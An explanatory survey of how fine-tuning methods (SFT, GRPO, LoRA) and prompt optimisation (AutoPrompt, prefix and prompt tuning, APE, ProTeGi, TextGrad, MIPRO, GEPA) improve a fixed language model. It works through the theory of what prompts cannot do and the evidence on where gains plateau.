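# Fine-tuning and prompt optimisation: how much they add to a fixed model, and where the gains stop

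## What is held fixed, what is changed, and how a gain is measured

Fine-tuning and prompt optimisation are the two main ways of making a trained language model better at a particular task. Fine-tuning trains the model a little further, which changes the numbers inside it. Prompt optimisation leaves those numbers alone and searches for a better prompt, the text given to the model. Changing the prompt alone can make a large difference. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one document. The model scored 38 percent at first and 69 percent after an automatic search had rewritten its instructions.

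In one step of their question-answering system, the model reads a summary of what the first search found and writes a second search query. The original instruction for that step was a single sentence naming the inputs and the output. Prompt optimisation replaced it with a long page of advice: not to paraphrase the original question, to look for the document that the first search missed, and to search for the wider region if the question concerns it but the summary covers only a small parish. The 31-point gain would presumably have been smaller if the starting point had been a careful hand-written prompt instead of one bare sentence.

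The numbers that stayed the same are the model's weights. The model uses them to turn an input text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining sets the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text and adjusting them to make each actual next token more probable. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Post-training, which is all the training after that, uses much smaller datasets and aims at a narrower range of behaviour.

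Papers use the term "base model" loosely. Strictly, a base model has only been pretrained. A starting model is whatever model an experiment begins from, and it has often had substantial post-training already. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, was a finished product. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, instead trained its R1-Zero model directly from a strict base model, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Some of a rise like that may come from learning things a finished product does by default, such as putting the answer where the grader looks for it, and the two scores alone don't show how much comes from better mathematics. Even a strict base model may have been pretrained on data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what later training added. The Qwen models, a popular choice, are known to have been, so Thinking Machines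 ran some of their experiments on a Llama model instead.

### The objective that prompting and training share

Agrawal and colleagues write down one objective that covers both kinds of adaptation. Let Π stand for the prompts and Θ for the weights. Given a task x, the system Φ produces an output. A metric μ then scores that output between 0 and 1 with the help of m, which is whatever the grader needs, such as the right answer or a set of software tests. The aim is to

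choose Π and Θ to maximise E[ μ( Φ(x; Π, Θ), m ) ], using at most B rollouts.

E is the average over the whole distribution of tasks, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task and its score. Rollouts are limited to B because they take time and money. If one method had ten times as many rollouts as another, the difference in their final scores would reflect the budgets as well as the methods.

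Each family of methods may touch only part of this:

| Method | What it may change | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | the words of Π | scores of rollouts, sometimes with written criticism |
| Soft prompts | trained vectors placed before the input, which need not match any words | usually example answers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Θ | example answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Θ | scores of the model's own rollouts |
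| LoRA | a small addition to Θ | whatever the training method it serves learns from |

### How the weights change

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs questions paired with example answers. For each answer, it adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the successive tokens and adjusts the weights to raise the total. This trains the model to imitate the answers, so what it learns depends on where they came from. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the answers may come from people, a stronger model or a search that kept only verified solutions. If no example shows the wanted behaviour, the SFT objective gives the model no way to find it.

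Reinforcement learning (RL) does without example answers. The model attempts a question, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. A common version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same question with one another. For G attempts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

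Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a maths question and only one is right, giving scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The squares of these distances average 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. An attempt's advantage is its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for the right attempt and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempt in proportion to 1.73, including tokens in any muddled step that did no harm, and lowers the probability of tokens in the wrong attempts. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference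 copy of the model.

If all four attempts are right, or all four wrong, every distance from the mean is zero and the question contributes nothing. As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. For example, DeepSeek-AI used sixteen attempts per question, and if only one of them succeeds, it has an advantage of 3.87. This bias may not matter much in practice. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared normalising over each question's attempts, normalising over the whole batch and not normalising at all, and the three performed about equally.

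Both SFT and RL can update every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small correction instead. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, low-rank adaptation uses

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, α is a constant, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. The saving is easy to count. One attention matrix in GPT-3, the largest model in their experiments, is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. At rank 4 the correction has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304, which is one for every 1,536 in the matrix.

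Thinking Machines found that this small correction matched full fine-tuning for SFT on small and medium-sized datasets, and for RL even at rank 1, as long as the learning rate was right and the correction covered all the layers. It did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset contained more information than the added parameters could store.

### Elicitation and teaching

A model can score higher after training for two reasons. Elicitation brings out an ability the model already has but does not show by default, while teaching gives it an ability or knowledge it did not have. The Interconnects newsletter post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that most post-training is elicitation. It compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams keep the same chassis and engine but gain a lot of speed by improving the aerodynamics. Projects such as OpenMathInstruct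 2, where scores kept improving with up to 14.3 million training examples, look more like teaching. Interconnects replies that most of that gain came early, but grants that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

It is hard to say what a language model already "has", because it gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any sequence of tokens, and so in a strict sense can already produce every answer. Li and Liu therefore define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more frequent, while creation enlarges the set. Which behaviours count as accessible depends on the budget, so an answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts is accessible with ten thousand attempts but not with ten. Li and Liu accept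 this, and offer the idea as a diagnostic aid without a unique way of measuring it.

Their analysis does show why a dramatic jump is poor evidence that training taught the model something new. When RL carries a penalty of strength β for leaving the reference model, the optimal distribution is each answer's original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 1 percent and a reward of 1, while a common wrong answer has a probability of 50 percent and a reward of 0. Their log-probabilities differ by 3.9, so the correct answer becomes the likelier of the two once β falls below 1/3.9, or about 0.26. The model's usual answer changes, even though training has only reweighted answers it could already give. GRPO also has to sample the correct answer before it can reinforce it. At 1 percent per attempt, about 15 percent of groups of sixteen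 will contain a success.

Li and Liu argue against classifying SFT as elicitation and RL as teaching, or the reverse. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can teach the student behaviour it would never have produced, and RL that stays close to its reference model may only amplify behaviour the model already had.

Before training, a model with a latent ability can get the same score as a model that lacks the ability. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart by measuring how much information a model absorbs in training. For each training example, they record how many bits worse the model's prediction is on first seeing it than the finished model's average on new data, then add up these excesses. Two models might both start at 1 bit of error per yes-or-no label and end at 0.1 bits, over the same 10,000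 examples. If one drops to 0.1 after ten examples, it has absorbed 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If the other improves steadily to the end, it has absorbed about 4,500. The small total suggests that the examples only drew out an ability the first model already had.

*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to comparable performance, in some cases a single example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. However, models also learn an answer format quickly and from little information, so a fast early rise in score can come from format alone. For that reason, Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself.

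### Headroom, plateaus and flat curves

Headroom is the gap between a model's present score and the best score a given method could reach with it. The plateau is the score a method approaches with a fixed starting model as its budget grows. Khatri and colleagues estimate the plateau of an RL run by fitting an S-shaped curve to its early scores. If the run starts at R₀ and the plateau is A, the headroom is A − R₀. Both quantities depend on the method as well as the model, so a model whose curve has gone flat under one method may still improve under another.

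Sometimes gains stop because of a limit in the training method. Khatri and colleagues changed the numerical precision of one calculation in the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, and its estimated plateau rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of their final recipe put the error of such estimates at about 0.02. The model and the questions were the same, so the training procedure had caused the lower plateau.

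Gains can also stop because the training questions have become too easy. Once the model gets every attempt at a question right, that question gives GRPO no training signal, so a longer run on a training set full of such questions adds little. The metric also limits the gain that can be measured, because no score can pass 100 percent, and if 5 percent of the answer key is wrong, a perfect solver will score about 95 percent.

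Khatri and colleagues found that, with the same recipe, the much larger Llama-4 Scout levelled off well above an 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL computation. This is good evidence that size limited the smaller model under that recipe. It cannot show that the smaller model had reached its limit, because a plateau under one method is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and nobody can try every method.

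### Which questions count

The objective is the average score over all tasks of a kind, but an experiment has only a sample of them. Researchers usually split this sample in three. The optimiser learns from the training set. They use the validation set to choose between candidates, such as rival prompts or saved versions of the model, and to decide when to stop. The test set gives the final score and should play no part in any choice. Agrawal and colleagues gave their optimisers full access to the training set, but only the scores, not the questions, from the validation set.

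Scores on training questions are weak evidence of a gain because a model can memorise the answers. Donoway and colleagues consider the extreme case of random labels, where training may reduce the error on those examples to zero but the model still predicts new labels no better than chance.

Validation scores are misleading in a less obvious way, because the prompt with the highest score is often there partly by luck. Suppose a search tests twenty prompts on 100 validation questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 50 percent. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best of the twenty will typically be around 59 percent. On new questions, that prompt will still average 50 percent. Searching over hundreds of prompts makes a high score by chance more likely, so the winner's validation score will typically overstate its accuracy by more.

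A test set guards against this only if its questions are new to the model, and questions that were already on the web may have been in the pretraining data. The test set also has to be large enough. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a three-point rise on a single run may come from one lucky answer.

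## Prompts trained by gradient descent, and what no prompt can do

Training a network involves calculating how the loss would change if each of its weights moved slightly. This calculation, called backpropagation, runs backwards from the answer through every layer. A language model first turns each input token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and backpropagation can calculate gradients for those numbers too. The gradients show which way each embedding would have to move to make the right answer more probable, even when the weights are frozen. They are ordinary derivatives, unlike the "textual gradients" of later prompt optimisers, which are written criticisms. Calculating them requires access to the model's internals, so nobody can do it for a model they can only send text to.

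A small step along the gradient usually produces a vector that matches no word. Researchers either look for a real word in roughly the right direction or train the vectors themselves, without requiring them to match words.

### Choosing words with a gradient

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for prompts made of real words. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two early models trained to fill in blanks, and turned each task into a blank to fill. For a film review, the input was the review, then a few "trigger" words that were the same for every review, then the blank.

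To replace a trigger word, Shin and colleagues took the gradient g of the right label's log-probability with respect to that word's embedding. Swapping the old word's embedding for a new embedding w should change the log-probability by roughly (w − old) · g. The old word's part is the same for every candidate, so ranking the whole vocabulary only takes the product w · g. This estimate is reliable only for small changes in the embedding, and the embeddings of two words can be far apart. They therefore ran the model with each of the top 10 or 100 candidates on a second batch of examples and kept the best.

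AutoPrompt's best prompt for RoBERTa was the review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and a blank. It got 91.4 percent of reviews right on SST-2, a standard test of whether a film review is positive or negative. A hand-written prompt, "this movie was" and a blank, got 85.2 percent, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa got 96.7 percent. For the smaller BERT, the figures were 82.3, 63.2 and 93.5 percent. Some of the gain over the hand-written prompt may not have come from the trigger words, because AutoPrompt also used the training data to choose which words in the blank counted as positive or negative, while the hand-written prompt counted only "fantastic" and "terrible".

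Shin and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what the models had learned in pretraining. A score reached with frozen weights is a lower bound on that. The nonsense prompt scored higher than the hand-written one, so the hand-written prompt's score was an underestimate of what the models had learned.

### Training the vectors directly

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. They put a short sequence of trainable vectors before the input x, at every layer of the model, and later tokens could attend to these vectors as if they were text. The objective is the one used in supervised fine-tuning,

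maximise Σᵢ log p( yᵢ | prefix, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ ),

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example answer, but only the prefix changes. Training the prefix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated it from a smaller matrix through an extra network, which they threw away afterwards.

A prefix of about 250,000 numbers, 0.1 percent of the model, matched full fine-tuning of GPT-2 at turning tables into sentences. It did less well than fine-tuning at summarising news articles with another model, BART, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 on a measure of overlap with human summaries. With little training data, the prefix did better than fine-tuning on average. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) reports that the prefix was more sensitive to its starting values than a prompt of real words when data was scarce.

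Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, simplified this further by training vectors at the input layer only. If P is the matrix of prompt vectors, X the embedded input and Y the right answer, the basic update is

P ← P + η · ∇_P log p( Y | [P; X] ),

where η is the learning rate. They made 30,000 such updates on batches of 32 examples, with a somewhat more elaborate optimiser. In the largest model they used, the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A prompt of five vectors therefore has 20,480 trained numbers, one for every 537,000 weights in the model. Their usual prompt of 100 vectors has 409,600.

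Lester and colleagues tested this on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning scored well below full fine-tuning on small T5 models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and it closed at 11 billion parameters. The largest model also did well with a single-vector prompt. Trained prompts sometimes did better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar datasets. After training on questions about Wikipedia, the prompted model scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks and the fine-tuned one 54.3, though fine-tuning scored slightly higher on two of the other five datasets.

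The frozen model in these experiments was T5 with some extra training. The original T5 had learned to fill in gaps marked by special symbols but had never been trained to continue ordinary text, so Lester and colleagues first trained it to do that for another 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as in its original pretraining. Without this, the mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never learned to produce a valid label. The largest model needed the extra training much less.

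Later papers disagree about how well prompt tuning compares with changing the weights. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, write that prompt tuning often matches or beats full fine-tuning. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, take it as known that it does worse than LoRA with a similar number of trained parameters. Both could be right if the result depends on the task. Most SuperGLUE answers are a label or a few words, so the prompt mainly has to get the model to choose between answers it can easily produce. The prefix fell behind on Li and Liang's summaries, which were longer.

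### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues proved that some tasks are out of reach for a prompt of any length, at least in a model with one layer. Their proof depends on how attention works. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in view, with positive weights that add up to one. If a prompt comes before the input, some share of the weight, 1 − s, goes to the prompt and the rest to the input. The result is

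s · v + (1 − s) · p,

where v is what attention would have produced from the input alone and p is what it produces from the prompt alone. A prompt can therefore pull the result towards p, but it has no other way to affect it.

Take the two inputs "river bank" and "savings bank", and suppose that the desired outputs at the word "bank" differ. In a model with four-dimensional vectors, attention without a prompt might give v = (0, 0, 1, 0) for the first input and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the second, while the desired outputs need attention to give (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). For the first input, the prompt has to satisfy

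(1 − s₁) · p = (1, 0, −s₁, 0),

so the first coordinate of p must be positive. For the second, it has to satisfy

(1 − s₂) · p = (0, 1, 0, −s₂),

so the first coordinate must be zero. But p is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the prompt and the shared word "bank". No prompt can fit both examples, and making it longer only changes p to some other single vector.

A dataset like this exists for any one-layer transformer that meets the theorem's conditions. The query, key and value matrices, which determine the attention weights and what gets averaged, must have full rank. The layer must be able to produce the desired outputs, and the two inputs must still be distinguishable after attention. There must also be enough dimensions, and four suffice if the feed-forward part, which processes each position after attention, has small enough weights to be invertible. Fitting an example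 means producing the desired output exactly.

Changing the weights removes the obstacle, because a trained feed-forward part can map the two attention results to any outputs. Wang and colleagues built three such datasets with ten-dimensional vectors. Beyond a certain length, longer prompts stopped reducing the error, while both fine-tuning and a rank-2 LoRA on the feed-forward part brought it almost to zero.

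The full-rank condition is unrealistic because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, each value matrix in BERT-base has a rank of about 64 in a space of 768 dimensions. They prove a similar result without that condition, for several attention heads and for approximate answers. The restriction to one layer matters more. After the first layer of a deeper model, the vector for "bank" already contains information about "river" or "savings", so the prompt's contribution in the next layer can differ between the two inputs. Wang and colleagues leave extending their construction to deeper models as an open problem.

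### A transformer that any prompt can steer

The same paper has a theorem that seems to point the other way. For any error ε and any limit on how steeply a function may change, there is a single transformer that can approximate every sequence-to-sequence function within that limit to within ε, given the right prompt for each function.

The proof amounts to building an enormous lookup table. Rounding inputs and outputs to a grid leaves a finite number of possible functions. The weights contain the instructions for all of them, and each function has its own prompt as an index. If the input and output are each one number rounded to 4 possible values, there are 4⁴ = 256 functions. If they are each two numbers, there are 16 possible inputs and 16 possible outputs, so there are 16¹⁶ functions, or about 18 billion billion.

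The two theorems are consistent because the first is about a given transformer and the second is about one designed by the mathematician. Nothing suggests that pretraining produces weights like those of the designed transformer. Meyer and colleagues calculated that a later construction of this kind, with vectors the size of BERT's, would need a prompt of more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorise two short input-output pairs. For comparison, the universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

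### How much a prompt can carry

Meyer and colleagues therefore asked what a prompt can do in any transformer, however deep. Their argument counts possibilities. Suppose a prompt of M vectors has to make the model give k chosen answers to k inputs, each m tokens long. Let r be the largest size of a token vector, ε the permitted error, and L the most by which the model can magnify a small change in its input. Two prompts that are very close together produce nearly the same answers, so the number of prompts that really differ is limited. Once there are more possible sets of answers than that, most sets are out of reach. This happens when k exceeds roughly

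(M / m) · log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε).

With r/ε = 30 and L = 100, the ratio of logarithms is 3.95. A prompt of 100 vectors could then set the answers to about 40 inputs of ten tokens each. For more inputs than that, the share of possible answer sets it can produce falls exponentially. Doubling the prompt's length at most doubles the number of inputs whose answers it can set.

A second theorem establishes a limit that holds however long the prompt is. Attention takes averages, so the effect of a very long prompt depends on the mix of vectors in it, and the model can distinguish only a limited number of mixes at a given precision. Both theorems also cover the attention used in GPT-style models, where each token attends only to earlier ones.

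The bounds are probably very loose for real models. L can be huge for a deep network, because each layer may magnify a change further. The theorems also count every possible set of answers, including random ones, which have no pattern to exploit. An instruction such as "translate into French" determines the answers for millions of inputs, because the model can already translate into French. The limit applies to new information, such as a long list of arbitrary facts.

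### When the prompt has to be made of words

Trained vectors can take any value, so any limit on what they can do also applies to words in the same positions. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several results about the further limits on prompts made of words.

They first show that finding the best word prompt is NP-hard. The proof turns 3-SAT, a hard problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once, into the search for a prompt that makes a specially built transformer answer correctly. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find the best prompt for every model and task, even when the task has only one question and answer. This result concerns the worst case, so a search may still find a very good prompt for an ordinary model.

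For some sets of questions, no transformer can be steered by word prompts alone to every possible set of answers, even if the prompt's length can grow polynomially with the length of the answers. This limit doesn't conflict with the universality theorems, which allow trained vectors, specially designed transformers or both.

A prompt can be too short or too long. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt has little effect on the average loss per token, since most of the text in view is the answer. If the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the question has little effect, and the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. However, their theorems show only that these effects eventually appear, not the length at which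 a particular model's answers will stop depending on the question, and the paper's experiments are small demonstrations.

The last result is about how many training examples it takes before success on them can be trusted to carry over to new ones. For prompts of up to ℓ tokens and a vocabulary of T, it is enough to have

N ≥ ( √(8ℓ ln(T+1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ)) )² / ε²

examples, where ε is the permitted gap between the two success rates and δ the risk of being wrong. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, a gap of 10 points and a 5 percent risk, this comes to about 890,000. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length at once, including ones that succeeded by luck. To check one finished prompt to the same accuracy on fresh questions, the standard bound asks for only about 185, which is a strong practical reason to keep a separate test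 set.

### Two coins

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the clearest example of a task that a model can be fine-tuned to do but not prompted to do. Genewein, Li and colleagues trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a new coin, whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best possible predictor for such data is Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. A well-trained network closely approximates this rule.

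A prompt for this predictor is a run of flips placed before the real ones. Suppose the new task is always the same coin, with a 20 percent chance of heads. A prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails brings the predicted chance of heads to 21/102, or 0.206, and a longer prompt with the same proportion of heads brings it closer to 0.2.

Now suppose that each sequence comes from one of two coins, chosen at random. One has a 20 percent chance of heads and the other 80 percent. The best predictor starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5. One head makes the 80 percent coin four times as likely as the other, so the prediction becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. More heads bring the prediction close to 0.8, but never above it.

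| Flips seen so far | Laplace's rule, no prompt | Prompt of three heads and three tails | Best for two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one head | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| two heads | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| ten heads | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a prompt, the predictor does well at first but ends up giving heads too high a probability. A balanced prompt makes its predictions change more slowly, which helps after ten heads but is much too slow after one. An unbalanced prompt makes the first prediction wrong. The task requires predictions that shift quickly and then level off, and adding flips to the prompt can't produce that. In Bayesian terms, the predictor starts by treating all biases as equally likely, and the flips reshape that belief into a single hump, but a task with two coins requires two humps. A prompt can produce two humps in some cases. For example, if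 pretraining had included no coins with a bias between 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave a hump on either side of the gap.

This proof covers only prompts made of actual flips. Trained vectors are inputs that never occurred in pretraining, so the limit it proves might not have applied to them. For the single coin, six trained vectors reached the best possible score, which none of the 64 sequences of six flips could. For the two coins, trained vectors improved the predictions but did not reach the optimum, even when there were 25 of them. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the transformer, because both can change how the network updates its prediction after each flip.

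The networks were tiny, with a single main layer, and nobody can write down the pretraining distribution of a large language model as precisely as that of the coins, so it is hard to say which tasks would be the equivalent of two coins. Genewein and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding by Petrov, Torr and Bibi that prompts and prefixes can elicit skills a model already has but may fail to teach tasks that need new patterns of attention.

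### The argument that prompting is enough

Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, argues nearly the opposite, that a starting model given the whole fine-tuning dataset as a prompt can come as close as desired to its fine-tuned version. The proof assumes unlimited context and computation, access to the dataset, and Turing completeness, meaning that transformers with unlimited resources can carry out any computation. Sharma reasons that the starting model can simulate the fine-tuned model because the latter is a computable function, and that the examples in the prompt specify which function to simulate.

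Access to the data is a reasonable assumption, since anyone who could fine-tune the model must have it. Unlimited context is reasonable only for simple tasks. Sharma estimates that about 500 examples would be enough for a simple linear classifier, which easily fits in a modern prompt. For text generation with 100 contexts and a vocabulary of 50,000, the paper's own example needs 4.6 billion samples, against the context of one million tokens that it gives for GPT-4.1. (The appendix loses a factor of the vocabulary size on the way to this figure, though a sharper standard argument does support it.)

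The weakest step in the proof is its use of Turing completeness, which means that for any given computation, some choice of weights can carry it out. The weights of a particular pretrained model may not do so when shown examples. The proof represents this gap by a term η, the error the model makes in learning from its prompt, and assumes that η is small. The paper reports no experiments that measure η.

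In the coin example, that error is large. Suppose the ideal coin predictor is given the fine-tuning data as a prompt, say twenty sequences of 50 flips, ten from each coin. The prompt contains about 500 heads and 500 tails, and the predictor treats them all as flips of one fair coin. If a new sequence then begins with ten heads, it predicts another head with probability 511/1012, or 0.505, when the right figure is 0.80. With more data of the same kind in the prompt, the prediction would stay even closer to 0.5.

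Genewein and colleagues also describe a predictor for which such a prompt would work. It would have to be pretrained on sequences divided into longer and longer segments, each produced afresh by the same process, so that it learned to treat earlier segments as examples of what comes next. Worked exercises and lists of questions with answers give ordinary text some of this structure, which is presumably part of why language models can learn from examples in a prompt.

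## Prompt search by written feedback against reinforcement learning

Since 2022, researchers have used language models to write candidate prompts for models they can reach only through text. In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues compared one such search method, GEPA, with reinforcement learning. GEPA did better on five of six tasks and used far fewer rollouts. Later experiments have raised doubts about how strong the reinforcement learning baseline was and about which parts of GEPA produced the gain.

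### From guessing prompts to criticising them

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called APE. The researchers showed a model five inputs with the right outputs and asked what instruction could have produced those outputs. They collected many guesses, scored each on a few examples, tested the promising ones on more, and kept the best. Over 24 small language tasks, the chosen instructions scored a trimmed average of 0.81, against 0.75 for instructions written by people. They also tried asking the model for variations on the best guesses and scoring those. This improved the typical candidate but hardly improved the best one, so they left the step out by default.

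Varying a prompt takes no account of why it failed. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) had a model diagnose the errors before rewriting the prompt. Their method, ProTeGi, runs a prompt on 64 examples, shows a model four of the errors at a time, and asks how the prompt could have caused them. They call the written answers gradients. A second request asks for a new prompt that fixes the stated problem, and a third asks for paraphrases of the new prompt.

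ProTeGi keeps four prompts at a time and considers eight successors of each, so it has 32 candidates to compare in every round. To save model calls, it gives the next test examples to the candidate with the highest value of

score so far + c · √( log t / n ),

where n is the number of examples that candidate has already had, t counts the rounds of testing, and c is a constant. A candidate can therefore earn more tests by scoring well or by having had few. With 25 tests per prompt, this rule led to a final score of 0.83 at detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Spreading the tests evenly led to 0.77. Across four classification tasks, ProTeGi beat a search in the style of APE by an average of 3.9 percent, and its scores peaked after about three rounds.

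The criticism can be bad. In one example, the model had failed to flag a user who asked about child grooming techniques "for a school project". The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the new prompt was for detecting messages about grooming, which is a different task. Testing the candidate prompts protects the search from mistakes like this.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended written criticism to systems with several steps. After a grader comments on an answer, TextGrad uses a model to work out how the answer should change. It then uses that criticism to work out how the prompt behind the answer should change. If several later steps use the same piece of text, TextGrad collects criticism from all of them. In one example, revising a prompt for counting questions raised accuracy from 77.8 to 91.9 percent. The new prompt included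 instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and check the total.

These methods do little to choose worked examples for the prompt. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, searched for instructions and examples together. Their optimiser, MIPRO, runs the whole system on training questions and saves the successful runs, which supply worked examples for every step. A language model writes candidate instructions, given a summary of the data and the program. MIPRO then tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches and fits a statistical model that predicts which untested combinations will do well.

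The predictions are necessary because there are so many combinations. Agrawal and colleagues ran the later version, MIPROv2, with 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each step, which gives a two-step system (18 × 18)² = 104,976 combinations. But MIPRO writes all its candidates before the search begins, so it cannot use failures during the search to improve their wording.

### Where the likeness to a gradient ends

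Written criticism resembles a gradient in the order in which it is produced. Backpropagation calculates the gradient at one layer from the gradient at the next, and TextGrad derives its criticism of the prompt from its criticism of the answer. Both can also combine several examples, backpropagation by adding numbers and TextGrad by joining texts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the gradient as a metaphor, and the other properties of gradients do not carry over to written criticism.

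If g is the gradient of the loss, a gradient descent step with a small step size α lowers the loss by about α · |g|². Revising a prompt in response to written criticism has no such guarantee and may make the prompt worse. There is also no step size to control how much of the prompt the model rewrites. A chain of criticisms lacks the exactness of the chain rule for derivatives, because each criticism is a model's judgement and may be wrong.

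A real gradient also depends on correct labels, because training on wrong ones pushes a network towards wrong answers. To test whether written feedback works the same way, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) put wrong answers into it in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. In twelve comparisons, the wrong answers never lowered the test score significantly. In another experiment, they ran 100 rounds on the same 30 training questions and found no sign that the prompts had memorised the answers. The prompts did not pick up wrong answers either, even when these were repeated in all 100 rounds.

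They also replaced TextGrad's sequence of requests with a single request for a better prompt. The sequence did significantly better only on the liar puzzles, and only when each new prompt replaced the old one without a validation test. These experiments could have missed moderate effects. Thirty runs per setting gave roughly a four in five chance of detecting a large difference, and the settings with a validation test had only five runs each. Wrong answers may still do small harm, but they should have done large harm if the method worked like gradient descent.

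Melcer and colleagues think this happens because prompt search mostly improves general habits, such as reasoning before answering or keeping within the length limit, which can improve even when the feedback is wrong. In one run on the liar puzzles, feedback from a critic model wrongly stated that a puzzle had a definite solution. The search turned this mistake into an instruction never to answer "unknown". That answer is sometimes right, but Claude had been giving it far too often, so the score went up.

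### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, works on systems made of several modules. A module is a call to the language model with its own prompt. The search starts with a pool containing only the original system and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the pool.
2. Run it on three training questions and save the traces, which contain each module's input, reasoning and output. Collect the score and any written feedback from the grader.
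3. Pick one module, taking the modules in turn. Give its prompt, the traces and the feedback to a language model and ask for better instructions.
4. Run the system with the new prompt on the same three questions.
5. Discard the new version if its score is no higher than the parent's. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average on the validation set.

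The feedback in step 2 can be much more informative than a score. For HotpotQA, it lists the relevant documents that the system has not yet found. In step 3, the model is asked to write down any strategy that would work on other questions, along with specialised facts about the task, because those facts may not be available later.

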